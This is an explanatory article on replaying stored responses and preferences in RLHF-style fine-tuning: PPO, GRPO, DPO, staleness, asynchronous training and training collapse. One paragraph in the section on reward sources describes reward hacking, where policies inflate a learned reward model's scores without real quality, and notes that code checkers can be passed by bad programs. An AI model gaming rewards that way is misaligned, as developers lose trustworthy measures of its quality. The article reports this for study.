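# Data replay and selective sampling in preference-based fine-tuning

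## What is replayed when a model is trained on human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. People compare the model's responses, and a training algorithm makes the kind they prefer more probable. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems produced with it.

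Generating responses with the model ties up costly hardware, and having people judge them is also expensive, so developers often use old responses and judgements more than once. Researchers call this experience replay, or replay. It means training again on data from earlier in the process instead of data generated for the current update. The difficulty is that the stored data stay the same while every update changes the model.

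### One round of training

The training algorithm treats a language model as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. This distribution is called the policy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the policy behind InstructGPT, and this is still the textbook method. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations, which are good answers for the policy to imitate, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers.

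Labellers ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt in a second set of about 33,000. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so one prompt could yield 6 to 36 preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline, while the other advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

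OpenAI then trained a reward model on these pairs. A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions untouched, which is why Ouyang and colleagues had to fix the zero point by hand: they shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

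In the last step, the policy generated responses to a third set of about 31,000 prompts, this time without human labels. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to earn higher scores. Each response, stored with its reward, is called a rollout. Developers can then repeat the process by collecting comparisons on the improved policy and training a new reward model on them. Anthropic did this about once a week in the work summarised by Wang and colleagues. At OpenAI, most of the comparisons came from the early, supervised policies and only some from later ones, so the InstructGPT reward model was already scoring a policy that differed from those that had produced most of its training comparisons.

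### What the update maximises

The policy update has a standard objective, here in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D,\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, with adjustable parameters θ, and $\mathcal D$ is the set of prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $r_\phi$ is the reward model, with its own parameters φ. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy, made after it was trained to imitate the demonstrations. KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this penalty keeps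 the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety.

The subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$ in the formula matters most for replay because it means the average is over responses that the current policy would generate. Stored responses came from a different distribution, so a training method has to correct for the mismatch, limit it or accept it.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed the method for reinforcement learning in general. For a language model the individual actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the objective reads

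$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position t and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response. The importance ratio $\rho_t$ divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that generated it. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline. If it is positive, training raises the token's probability. The clip function holds the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, with ε typically 0.2, and taking the smaller of the two terms removes any incentive to push a token further once it has moved 20% in the favoured direction. PPO therefore involves two older policies, which are easy to confuse: $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$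 stays frozen for the whole run, whereas $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ advances with each new batch.

Schulman and colleagues tested the objective with and without clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, where the reward came from the simulator rather than human preferences. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because the score on one task was very low.

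Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the recent replay work uses, keeps PPO's clipping but simplifies how the advantage is computed. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The group average replaces the baseline that PPO estimates with a separately trained value model.

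Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes another route and needs no fresh responses at all. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turning this round expresses the reward as β times the log of the ratio between policy and reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt that term cancels, so the policy can take the reward model's place in the Bradley–Terry formula:

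$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-m(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad m(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

In this formula $\mathcal D$ is a set of preference pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The quantity m(y) is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference's, so it is positive when the policy's is higher. Minimising the loss makes the preferred response more probable relative to the reference and the rejected one less probable. Each pair also has a weight that shrinks as the policy learns the preference. At the start the policy and reference are identical, and the weight is 0.5. If β = 0.1 and training has made the preferred response ten times as probable as before and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the weight is about 0.39.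 The loss is averaged over $\mathcal D$ rather than over samples from $\pi_\theta$, so DPO normally reuses stored pairs. A variant, online DPO, forms the pairs from newly generated responses and uses a reward model to choose the preferred one.

### Four kinds of stored data

The word "replay" covers at least four practices, and the stored material ages differently in each.

A developer can store prompts alone. *Prompt replay* (2026) describes such a scheme for GRPO. When a prompt is reused, the current policy generates a new group of responses and each receives a new reward, so no response is out of date. A prompt must wait a set number of steps between uses and can be reused only a limited number of times. The scheme ranks old prompts by how close the policy's recorded success rate on them is to one half, but this record can become outdated, since a prompt that the policy solved half the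 time a hundred steps ago may now be easy. The scheme also saves only a limited amount of computation, because the policy must still generate every response.

Storing rollouts with their rewards saves more work, but the stored data goes stale sooner. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the replay buffer stores old rollouts along with their probabilities under the policy that generated them, which are needed to compute the importance ratio. As training continues, the current policy may no longer produce such a response, the advantage refers to a baseline that has since moved, and any priority score that marked the rollout as worth repeating describes an earlier policy. A subtler problem arises in PPO-based RLHF, which usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token before computing advantages. A reward stored in that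 form includes the old policy's penalty. GRPO keeps the reward and the penalty separate.

The human judgement in a preference pair lasts well. Someone who preferred the more polite of two emails last month will probably still prefer it today. But the comparison becomes less relevant as the policy changes, because both responses reflect the tendencies and mistakes of an old policy, and the current one may make mistakes that no stored pair contains. Rafailov and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they used public datasets without access to the original model. They first fine-tuned their reference policy on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

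The last kind of replayed data is older demonstrations and pretraining text, which developers use to keep a model from losing what it already knew, rather than to teach it what people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues added updates on pretraining text to their PPO updates after they saw performance drop on several public language tests. The policy never generated this material, so counting updates since its creation makes little sense. It can still be unsuitable. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that open models rarely come with their training data, so developers have to substitute a similar corpus. Demonstrations can also become outdated, because RLHF may make a policy better than the answers it first imitated, and imitating them again would then make it worse.

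### How old, and how often

Data are on-policy if the current policy generated them and off-policy if an earlier or different one did. Papers apply these terms differently. Wang and colleagues count samples from the policy's previous steps as on-policy, while Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, call training on them off-policy. The stricter usage is more helpful here because it shows how quickly data become off-policy. PPO makes several passes over each batch, which is already the mildest kind of replay, because the batch no longer comes from the current policy after the first gradient step.

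The staleness of a rollout is the number of updates the policy has undergone since generating it. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied staleness in a summarisation task with a learned reward model. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges, both to label the preference data and to determine the final win rates. In each round, the policy generated N mini-batches and then trained on them one after another. With N = 1, all the data are on-policy. With N = 64, the last mini-batch is already 63 updates old when the policy first trains on it. Win rates under PPO fell as N grew. Because the data became stale without being repeated, the experiment separates the effect of age from the effect of repetition.

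Some methods keep a short queue of recent rollouts and reuse them in training. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from an automatic check of the answer. They delete every rollout above a fixed age, and they add old rollouts to a full batch of new ones without displacing any. In *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026), another method for GRPO, the rollouts in the pool were on average 3.32 steps old, and those used in training averaged 2.67. Replay buffers in older reinforcement learning usually held much older data.

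Some methods keep responses for longer. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* lowers a rollout's priority as it ages. *RLEP* (2025), a method for reasoning tasks, collects rollouts from a training run that has already converged, then restarts training from the beginning and mixes them with new ones. The stored rollouts come from a more capable policy than the one learning from them. Ordinary DPO is the extreme case, because it trains on a fixed offline dataset and adds no new responses.

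The amount of replay is set separately from the age of the data. The replay ratio is the number of replayed samples per fresh sample, so at a ratio of 1, half of the policy's training data is replayed. Papers differ in how they express this amount. *Prompt replay* caps the replayed fraction of the batch, and a fraction of one half corresponds to a ratio of 1.

How many times data can usefully be repeated depends on what they are used for. InstructGPT's developers trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times. Its validation loss showed overfitting after the first pass, yet human ratings kept improving. Repetition harmed the reward model much sooner. When the developers shuffled all the comparisons together, each response appeared in several separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

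### One response, three updates later

Suppose the policy answers the prompt about the late assignment with a polite apology, and the reward model scores the answer 1.8. Other answers to the prompt average 1.0, so using that average as the baseline gives an advantage of 0.8. The token "apologize" had a probability of 0.40 when the policy generated it. The policy trains on the answer once right after generating it. The developer then stores the answer in a buffer and replays it in each of the next three updates. The numbers below are invented and change faster than real ones would, to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

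| Update | Staleness | Token's probability now | Importance ratio | What PPO does to the token | Advantage against today's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | raises it | 0.8 |
| First replay | 1 | 0.46 | 1.15 | raises it | 0.5 |
| Second replay | 2 | 0.50 | 1.25 | nothing (clipped) | 0.2 |
| Third replay | 3 | 0.28 | 0.70 | raises it | −0.1 |

At the second replay, the ratio has passed 1.2, so clipping removes the token's contribution to the gradient. Before the third replay, training on other prompts lowers the token's probability to 0.28, which gives a ratio of 0.70. This is also outside the clipping range, but PPO clips only on the upper side when the advantage is positive, so the update raises the probability again.

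That would be fine if the answer were still a good one. By this time, though, the policy's new answers to the prompt average 1.9, and the stored answer with its 1.8 is slightly below par. Had the policy written the same text today, training would have made it less likely. The stored advantage of 0.8 makes it more likely. Clipping limits how far a token moves and cannot tell that the direction is out of date. Recomputing the advantage would help, but a current average requires new responses to the same prompt, and avoiding those was the point of replay. (A real response also contains hundreds of tokens, each with its own ratio.)

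A preference pair containing the same answer would have become outdated in a different way. The apology is still better than the advice to blame a busy schedule, so it would still be correct to use DPO to train the policy to prefer it. But if the policy stopped giving the bad advice two updates ago, it would learn little more from the pair.

### Why developers replay anyway

The most common reason for replaying responses is that generating them is slow. A language model writes one token at a time, and *ReFlow* (2026) notes that this decoding often takes up most of the time needed to produce rollouts. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, which studies agents that act over many steps, reports that generation often takes more than 70% of total training time. The choice of software can add to the delay. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that a specialised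 generation library produced text from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library. Running generation and training on separate processors is worthwhile, but one set then has to wait for the other unless training can use slightly old responses.

Labels are the other large expense. OpenAI had to recruit, screen and instruct its contractors, and Rafailov and colleagues say that practitioners would rather reuse public preference datasets than collect new ones. Demonstrations typically cost even more, according to Zeng and colleagues. A third reason to replay data is to limit forgetting, which applies more to older text than to rollouts.

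Rollouts have nevertheless rarely been replayed in language-model training. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* attributes this to a prevailing belief that good performance requires fresh data, and disputes that belief for cases where generation takes a lot of compute. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists off-policy training with a value model among the techniques the field has barely explored.

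### Where the reward comes from

Yang and colleagues sort rewards by source: a model trained on preference data, a rule that checks the output, or a language model acting as judge. Much of the recent work on replay uses rules, because they are easy to write for mathematics and code. A rule can check whether a final answer matches the reference or a program passes its tests. There are good reasons to be cautious about applying these results to human feedback.

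A checker gives the same result on a stored answer however much the policy changes, and it is about as reliable on new answers as on old ones. A learned reward model is an estimate from a limited set of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs on some labellers and tested it on others, it predicted the new labellers' choices 69.6% of the time, and even for the labellers it had trained on, it was right 72.4% of the time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only slightly more often, on 72.6% of comparisons. A rule that selects rollouts with unusually high rewards will mostly pick correct answers if the rewards come from a checker, but with a learned reward model it will also pick answers scored too high by mistake, and replay then rewards the same mistake several times.

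These errors grow as training goes on. In an Anthropic experiment that Wang and colleagues describe, researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one model and used the other to evaluate the policies independently. The two models' scores were similar at first but diverged at high rewards, where the first model's scores were too high. This is the beginning of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without the quality they should measure. Checkers can be exploited too, since a bad program can pass a limited set of tests, but a developer can at least inspect the tests.

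A reward model may score old rollouts more reliably than the newest ones, because the old ones are closer to the responses it was trained on. Experiments that use a checker instead of a reward model cannot test this.

Developers who collect new human feedback also retrain the reward model, a step that has no counterpart in training on mathematics. Since only differences between scores matter, the new reward model can have a different zero point, and a stored score of 1.8 from the old model may not be comparable with the new scores. The developer has to score the stored responses again before comparing them with new ones.

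## How much does reusing old responses hurt?

The effect of reusing old responses ranges from no harm to the loss of everything a policy has learned. The first controlled measurements, from 2024, used fairly small policies trained against learned reward models. The newest, from 2026, use math problems with automatic checkers and include a kind of breakdown that the earlier work barely examined.

### The same data in a different order

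In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether stored data do harm by training two policies on exactly the same responses and changing only the order. They wanted to know why offline training, which uses a fixed set of preference pairs, usually gives worse results than online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses.

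In place of human judges, the researchers used an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts which is better. They used it to relabel four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and a set from Chat Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. Offline policies trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on those same pairs and used it to label each new pair of responses. Online training therefore relied on a learned reward and had no extra preference data. This makes its advantage harder to explain than in a video game, where further play reveals true scores.

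The policies had 770 million parameters and trained with Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO. In the notation of the DPO loss, IPO's loss for one pair is

$$\Big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-m(y_l)\,]-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2.$$

DPO's loss always falls as the gap between the two responses widens, while IPO's loss is lowest when the gap reaches a fixed size. At the usual setting of β = 0.1, that target is 5, which means the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's should grow to about 150 times its starting value. Online and offline runs used the same loss and differed only in where the responses came from. A standard run made 4,000 updates, each on 32 pairs.

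Tang and colleagues evaluated each policy by having the large preference model compare its responses on 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, which was strong because it had trained online against the large model itself. They plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the starting policy. In every run, the win rate first rose and later fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, so comparing win rates only at the last update would have confused how far a policy had moved with how well it performed at a given KL divergence.

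Online training generally did better than offline training at equal KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The margin was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Offline training had more tuning, with three learning rates, three values of β and up to 20,000 updates, while the online runs used a single setting.

In the replay experiment that followed, the researchers saved every pair that an online run had generated, with its label, and trained a fresh copy of the starting policy on the saved data.

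The second run reproduced the first when it used the pairs in their original order. The training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of each other for most of the run, and the final policies performed alike. But the match had to be exact. When the second run lost one or two batches to a computer fault, the learning curves diverged drastically. Storing the data did no harm in itself. When the second run trained on each pair, its policy was practically identical to the one that had written the responses, so the data were still on-policy.

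The researchers then shuffled the pairs, keeping the prompts, responses and labels the same. Most of the benefit disappeared, and policies trained on the shuffled data did little better than those trained on the ordinary offline pairs.

Chat Arena was the exception, as the shuffled data brought the policy much closer to the online result there and the order of the pairs seems to have mattered less. Online training had a smaller lead on this dataset to begin with, which may be relevant.

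The researchers also tried partial shuffling, in which pairs moved only a limited distance from their original places. As they shuffled more, performance at a given KL divergence held steady at first and then dropped considerably, so slightly off-policy data did no harm.

A full shuffle is a harsher test than most replay. A replay buffer holds only responses from earlier versions of the policy, but with a shuffled dataset the policy may also have to learn, in its first updates, from responses that a much later version wrote. The experiment is good evidence that order matters, but it doesn't separate the damage caused by old responses from the damage caused by responses that arrived too early.

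### Good responses from a stronger policy

Shuffling also moves the weak responses from early training towards the end of the run, where they might harm a policy that already produces better ones. If poor response quality were the cause, training on better responses should fix the problem. To test this, Tang and colleagues generated both responses in every pair with the final online policies, which had very high win rates, and had the large preference model choose the winner. They then trained the starting policy on these pairs for 20,000 updates.

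Training on these pairs improved the policy only slightly, and its win rate stayed low. According to the theory behind IPO, such training should produce a policy that beats the one that generated the pairs. The theory assumes that the data-generating policy gives every possible response some chance of appearing, but after long training a real policy puts most of its probability on a small share of them.

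Further datasets helped to separate the effect of response quality from that of closeness to the starting policy. One paired responses from the starting policy with responses from the online policy after 800 updates. Another paired responses from the online policy after 800 updates with responses from it after 4,000. The paired responses differed markedly in both datasets, and the second had better responses overall, but the first gave better results. To work well, these pairs needed at least one response from the starting policy. The original offline pairs were also hard to beat, and they too were close to the starting policy, because the researchers had fine-tuned it on those responses.

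In these experiments, a mediocre response that the policy might have generated was more useful than an excellent one that it would not have. It is less clear whether this holds when a developer mixes such responses with fresh ones, as RLEP does.

Two further results limit how far the shuffle experiment generalises. When the researchers repeated it with best-of-2, a simpler loss that trains the policy to imitate the better response in each pair and ignores the other, training on shuffled data matched online training at equal KL divergence. They also tried policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of the three tasks they compared, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed considerably as the policy grew, while the gap between ordinary offline and online data narrowed more slowly. Larger policies may be better at learning from data in the wrong order, though the researchers also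 cut batch sizes and training steps for the larger models to save computation.

### Generating less often

Developers commonly generate a large batch and train on it piece by piece, but rarely shuffle a whole run. In a summarisation experiment, Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the number N of mini-batches per round of generation. Each run made 256 updates on 512 summaries each, about 130,000 summaries in all. The policy generated new summaries 256 times with N = 1, but only four times with N = 64. At N = 64, the average summary was 31.5 updates old when the policy trained on it.

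The policy had 410 million parameters and trained against a learned reward model. Win rates are against human-written summaries. Under PPO, the win rate was highest at N = 1 and almost the same at N = 2. Beyond that, each doubling of N lowered it by roughly the same amount.

When win rate is plotted against KL divergence from the starting policy, all values of N fall on the same curve. PPO moved along this curve more slowly with stale data, so the resulting policy had a lower win rate than one trained on fresh data. At the same KL divergence, the two had about the same win rate.

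That differs from the Google DeepMind result, in which shuffled data gave a worse policy at the same distance. The algorithms differed, but so did the staleness of the data. In the summarisation runs, every summary was generated at most 63 updates before it was used. In a full shuffle of 4,000 updates, a response could be used thousands of updates before or after its original position.

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared PPO with three alternatives, including online DPO and RLOO. RLOO is a simpler method that compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of training a value model. PPO did best on fresh data, but both PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as N grew. Online DPO lost less. At N = 4 it reached a higher win rate at a lower KL divergence than the other methods, and it was the only one that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64.

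Online DPO generates two responses per prompt. To test whether this explained its advantage, the researchers added a best-of-2 method, which also generates two responses but trains only on the better one. Best-of-2 still performed worse when trained on older responses, and the researchers suspect that online DPO is robust because it contrasts a good response with a bad one.

This can be consistent with the finding that best-of-2 was the loss for which shuffling did not matter, because the two groups measured different things. The DeepMind group compared policies at equal KL divergence and pooled results over several settings, while Noukhovitch and colleagues compared policies after a fixed number of updates. With stale data, best-of-2 could perform just as well at a given KL divergence but need more updates to reach it.

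Using a larger policy also reduced the harm from stale data, but using a larger reward model did not. With online DPO and a 410-million-parameter reward model, the smallest policy ended far from the best results at N = 16 and N = 32, while a 2.8-billion-parameter policy was still close to its best at N = 64. With a larger reward model, the policy reached the same win rate without moving as far from its starting point, but stale data hurt it just as much. At N = 64, the smallest reward model even gave the highest win rate. A developer who wants to generate less often therefore gains more from a larger policy than from a larger reward model, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters, the size of the largest policy tested.

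### When the best responses are already likely

The harm from reusing old responses also depends on how far the policy has to move during training. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, built artificial tasks in which the true reward depended only on the length of a response. They trained the policy against a reward model learned from preference pairs, but could calculate the true reward by measuring the response's length.

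In one task the best response was the shortest possible, which the starting policy rarely produced. The researchers kept the mini-batch at 64 responses and generated between 64 and 256 at a time, so the data were at most three updates old. Even with data this fresh, PPO shortened its responses more slowly when it generated more at once. In a second task the best length was the dataset average, about 203, which the starting policy already favoured. Here the size of the generated batch had no significant effect, and the other algorithms tested, REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression, gave similar results.

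In a third, harder version, short responses were again the best, but the researchers cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to a much shorter length. The reward model therefore learned mostly from text unlike the policy's own, and the advantage of fresh data grew considerably.

The next experiments used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for training on instructions, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model that imitates human preferences. As before, generating more responses at a time lowered the reward, both for REINFORCE and for reward-weighted regression. Stale data seems to be most harmful when training has to change the policy a lot, so a developer who wants only a small adjustment can probably use more of it.

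### Using a response more than once

In all these experiments on batch size, the policy trained on each response once. Replay usually trains on old responses more than once, and there is less evidence about the effect of repetition than of age.

On the shortest-response task, Tajwar and colleagues let the policy make several updates on each batch of responses before generating another. PPO did about as well with eight updates per batch as with one. Best-of-N, which imitates the highest-scoring of several responses, did better with two updates than with one for the same number of generated responses, but many more than two did harm. The researchers attribute the difference to PPO's clipping, since best-of-N has nothing to stop the policy from copying an old response repeatedly. In a simpler test with ten-token responses and an exactly known reward, repeated updates generally slowed learning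 under reward-weighted regression, although five updates per batch worked better than two, and ten better than seven.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tried one, two and three updates per mini-batch in their summarisation task, using online DPO and a learned reward model. For the two smaller policies, repeating updates raised the win rate obtained from a given number of summaries. But at every size, repetition made the policy move further from its starting point to reach a given win rate. Stale data hurt PPO differently, without changing how far the policy moved to reach a given win rate.

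A few extra passes over recent data can therefore help. But these experiments provide little evidence about replay buffers that reuse a response many updates later, because all the repeats took place before the policy generated its next batch.

### One update behind

If N = 1 and N = 2 give nearly the same result, a developer can save time by training on data that is one update old. Noukhovitch and colleagues reserved one processor for generating responses while the others trained on the previous batch. They call this asynchronous training, as opposed to the usual synchronous setup, in which generation and training take turns.

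On summarisation, asynchronous online DPO matched the synchronous win rate and KL divergence at all three policy sizes, and it was 25% faster at 2.8 billion parameters. The synchronous runs generated their text with slower software, so training on stale responses does not account for all of the speedup. Two larger comparisons are fairer because both sides used the same fast generation library. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to follow instructions from a reward model trained on GPT-4o's judgements. In the second, a 1-billion-parameter model solved grade-school mathematics problems, and a checker gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

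| Task and algorithm | Source of reward | Synchronous result | Asynchronous result | Minutes, synchronous | Minutes, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, online DPO | Learned | 57.2% | 57.2% | 213 | 154 |
| Chatbot, PPO | Learned | 53.0% | 52.6% | 507 | 446 |
| Mathematics, online DPO | Checker | 52.2% | 52.6% | 218 | 129 |

The chatbot results are win rates against human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4o, and the mathematics results are the share of test problems solved. The delay did not meaningfully reduce quality in any of the cases.

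The savings are somewhat smaller than the headline figures suggest. For the chatbot, Noukhovitch and colleagues report a 38% reduction in time, from 230 to 142 minutes, but elsewhere in the same paper they give the times shown in the table, 213 and 154 minutes. That is a 28% reduction, which better matches the time per update, 54 seconds in the synchronous run and 39 seconds in the asynchronous one. Their 68% figure for mathematics is an increase in speed, and the time fell by 41%.

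For the 2.8-billion-parameter summarisation model, training took twice as long as generation, which left the generating processor idle half the time. The researchers used that time to generate four summaries per prompt instead of two, and trained on the best and worst of the four. The reward gap between those two was about twice as large as before. Training then needed half as many updates, and the whole run was about 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, although the policy again drifted further from its starting point.

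### Lower accuracy with automatic checkers

Asynchronous training has since become common, and researchers in 2026 have studied staleness mainly on mathematics problems. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, making 4, 8 or 16 updates per round of generation. They generated data in proportion to the number of updates, so each rollout was used once, although they describe this as reusing rollouts. Their setting therefore corresponds to N in the summarisation experiment.

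Accuracy on the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competition problems fell as the number of updates per round increased. This happened with GRPO and with two variants that clip differently: DAPO, which lets probabilities rise further, and GSPO, which computes a single importance ratio for a whole response. A correction that Li and colleagues propose raised accuracy at every level of staleness, but accuracy still fell as staleness increased. They report that the policies had largely converged after 400 of the 1,600 updates. If so, the stale runs had levelled off at a lower accuracy rather than just learning more slowly.

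The same researchers saw worse results in a larger model with 30 billion parameters. It was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts. The generation software and the training software can select different parts for the same token, so the stored probabilities are slightly wrong even if the model hasn't been updated since it generated the response. Under ordinary DAPO, accuracy peaked and then declined, the gradients grew about a hundredfold, and the policy lost nearly all variety in its responses. Evidently, this mismatch can make even fresh data off-policy enough to ruin a run.

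### Good progress, then collapse

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, investigated where such breakdowns begin. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, using plain GRPO and an automatic checker. The copy of the policy that generated responses received new weights every S updates, so the age of the data rose from 0 to S−1 updates within each cycle, as it does with N mini-batches per round. They tested every combination of three values of S and four learning rates (η), which set the size of each update, and counted a run as collapsed when the average reward dropped abruptly and severely.

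The two models gave identical results:

| S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | collapse at update 32 | collapse at 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 160 | stable |
| 32 | collapse at 32 | collapse at 64 | collapse at 160 | collapse at 320 |

Whether a run stays stable depends on the product of staleness S and learning rate η, not on either alone. Every run with Sη up to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run with Sη of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Additional runs of the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 narrowed the gap between these values. At a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ (Sη = 2.56 × 10⁻⁶), the model trained for about 1,400 updates without trouble.

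To double the updates per round, a developer would have to halve the learning rate. Each update would then change the policy less, so some of the time saved on generation would go into extra updates.

The timing of collapse followed a separate rule. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before collapse was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in all nine collapsing settings, regardless of S. Greater staleness could cause a run to collapse, but among the runs that collapsed, more staleness did not make it happen sooner. This regularity is partly due to coarse measurement. Song and colleagues dated each collapse to the end of a cycle, so at S = 32 they could not distinguish a collapse at the tenth update from one at the thirty-second. Most settings were also run only once, although three repetitions for the larger model at S = 32 gave the same collapse times.

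Under the second rule, halving the learning rate may make a run stable or may only double the time until it collapses. Before the collapse, the two cases can look alike. In the 3-billion-parameter model, unstable runs could improve on both training and validation problems before losing those gains. The researchers checked whether the similarity between successive gradients could serve as a warning, but near the stability boundary it rose only shortly before the reward fell.

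When Qwen3-8B was also trained at S = 16, three learning rates led to quick gains followed by collapse, at 64, 128 and 320 updates. The lowest rate, 10⁻⁷, produced slower but steady progress for about 800 updates and a validation accuracy of about 67%. The accumulated learning rate reached twice the level it had with the Llama models before training failed, so the constants are not universal.

These thresholds may not carry over even between two similar experiments. At S = 16 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, Song and colleagues' Qwen3-8B collapsed after 64 updates. Li and colleagues trained the base version of that model on the same collection of problems, also using GRPO with 16 updates per round and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Over 1,600 updates, they describe a loss of accuracy but no collapse. The different starting checkpoint or some other detail of the set-up may be responsible. For now, the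 inverse relation between staleness and learning rate is a reasonable guide to tuning, but developers have to find the numerical threshold for each model.

### Slower progress, a lower level or collapse

A statement such as "stale data reduced performance by five points" could describe three quite different situations, and they call for different responses.

The mildest harm is slower progress. PPO on stale summaries is the best example, because the policy stayed on the same curve but had not got as far along it. More updates should make up most of the difference, and if generation takes enough compute, the extra updates may take less than generating fresh summaries would. However, the summarisation runs all ended after 256 updates, so nobody has confirmed that the stalest run would have caught up.

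When performance levels off at a lower point, training for longer doesn't help, so a developer has to change the data or the algorithm. This happened with the shuffled data at DeepMind, at least for the small policies outside Chat Arena. Changing the learning rate or the amount of regularisation didn't close the gap, and past a certain point more training reduced the win rate. The loss of accuracy in Qwen3-8B-Base is probably another example, given how early the runs levelled off.

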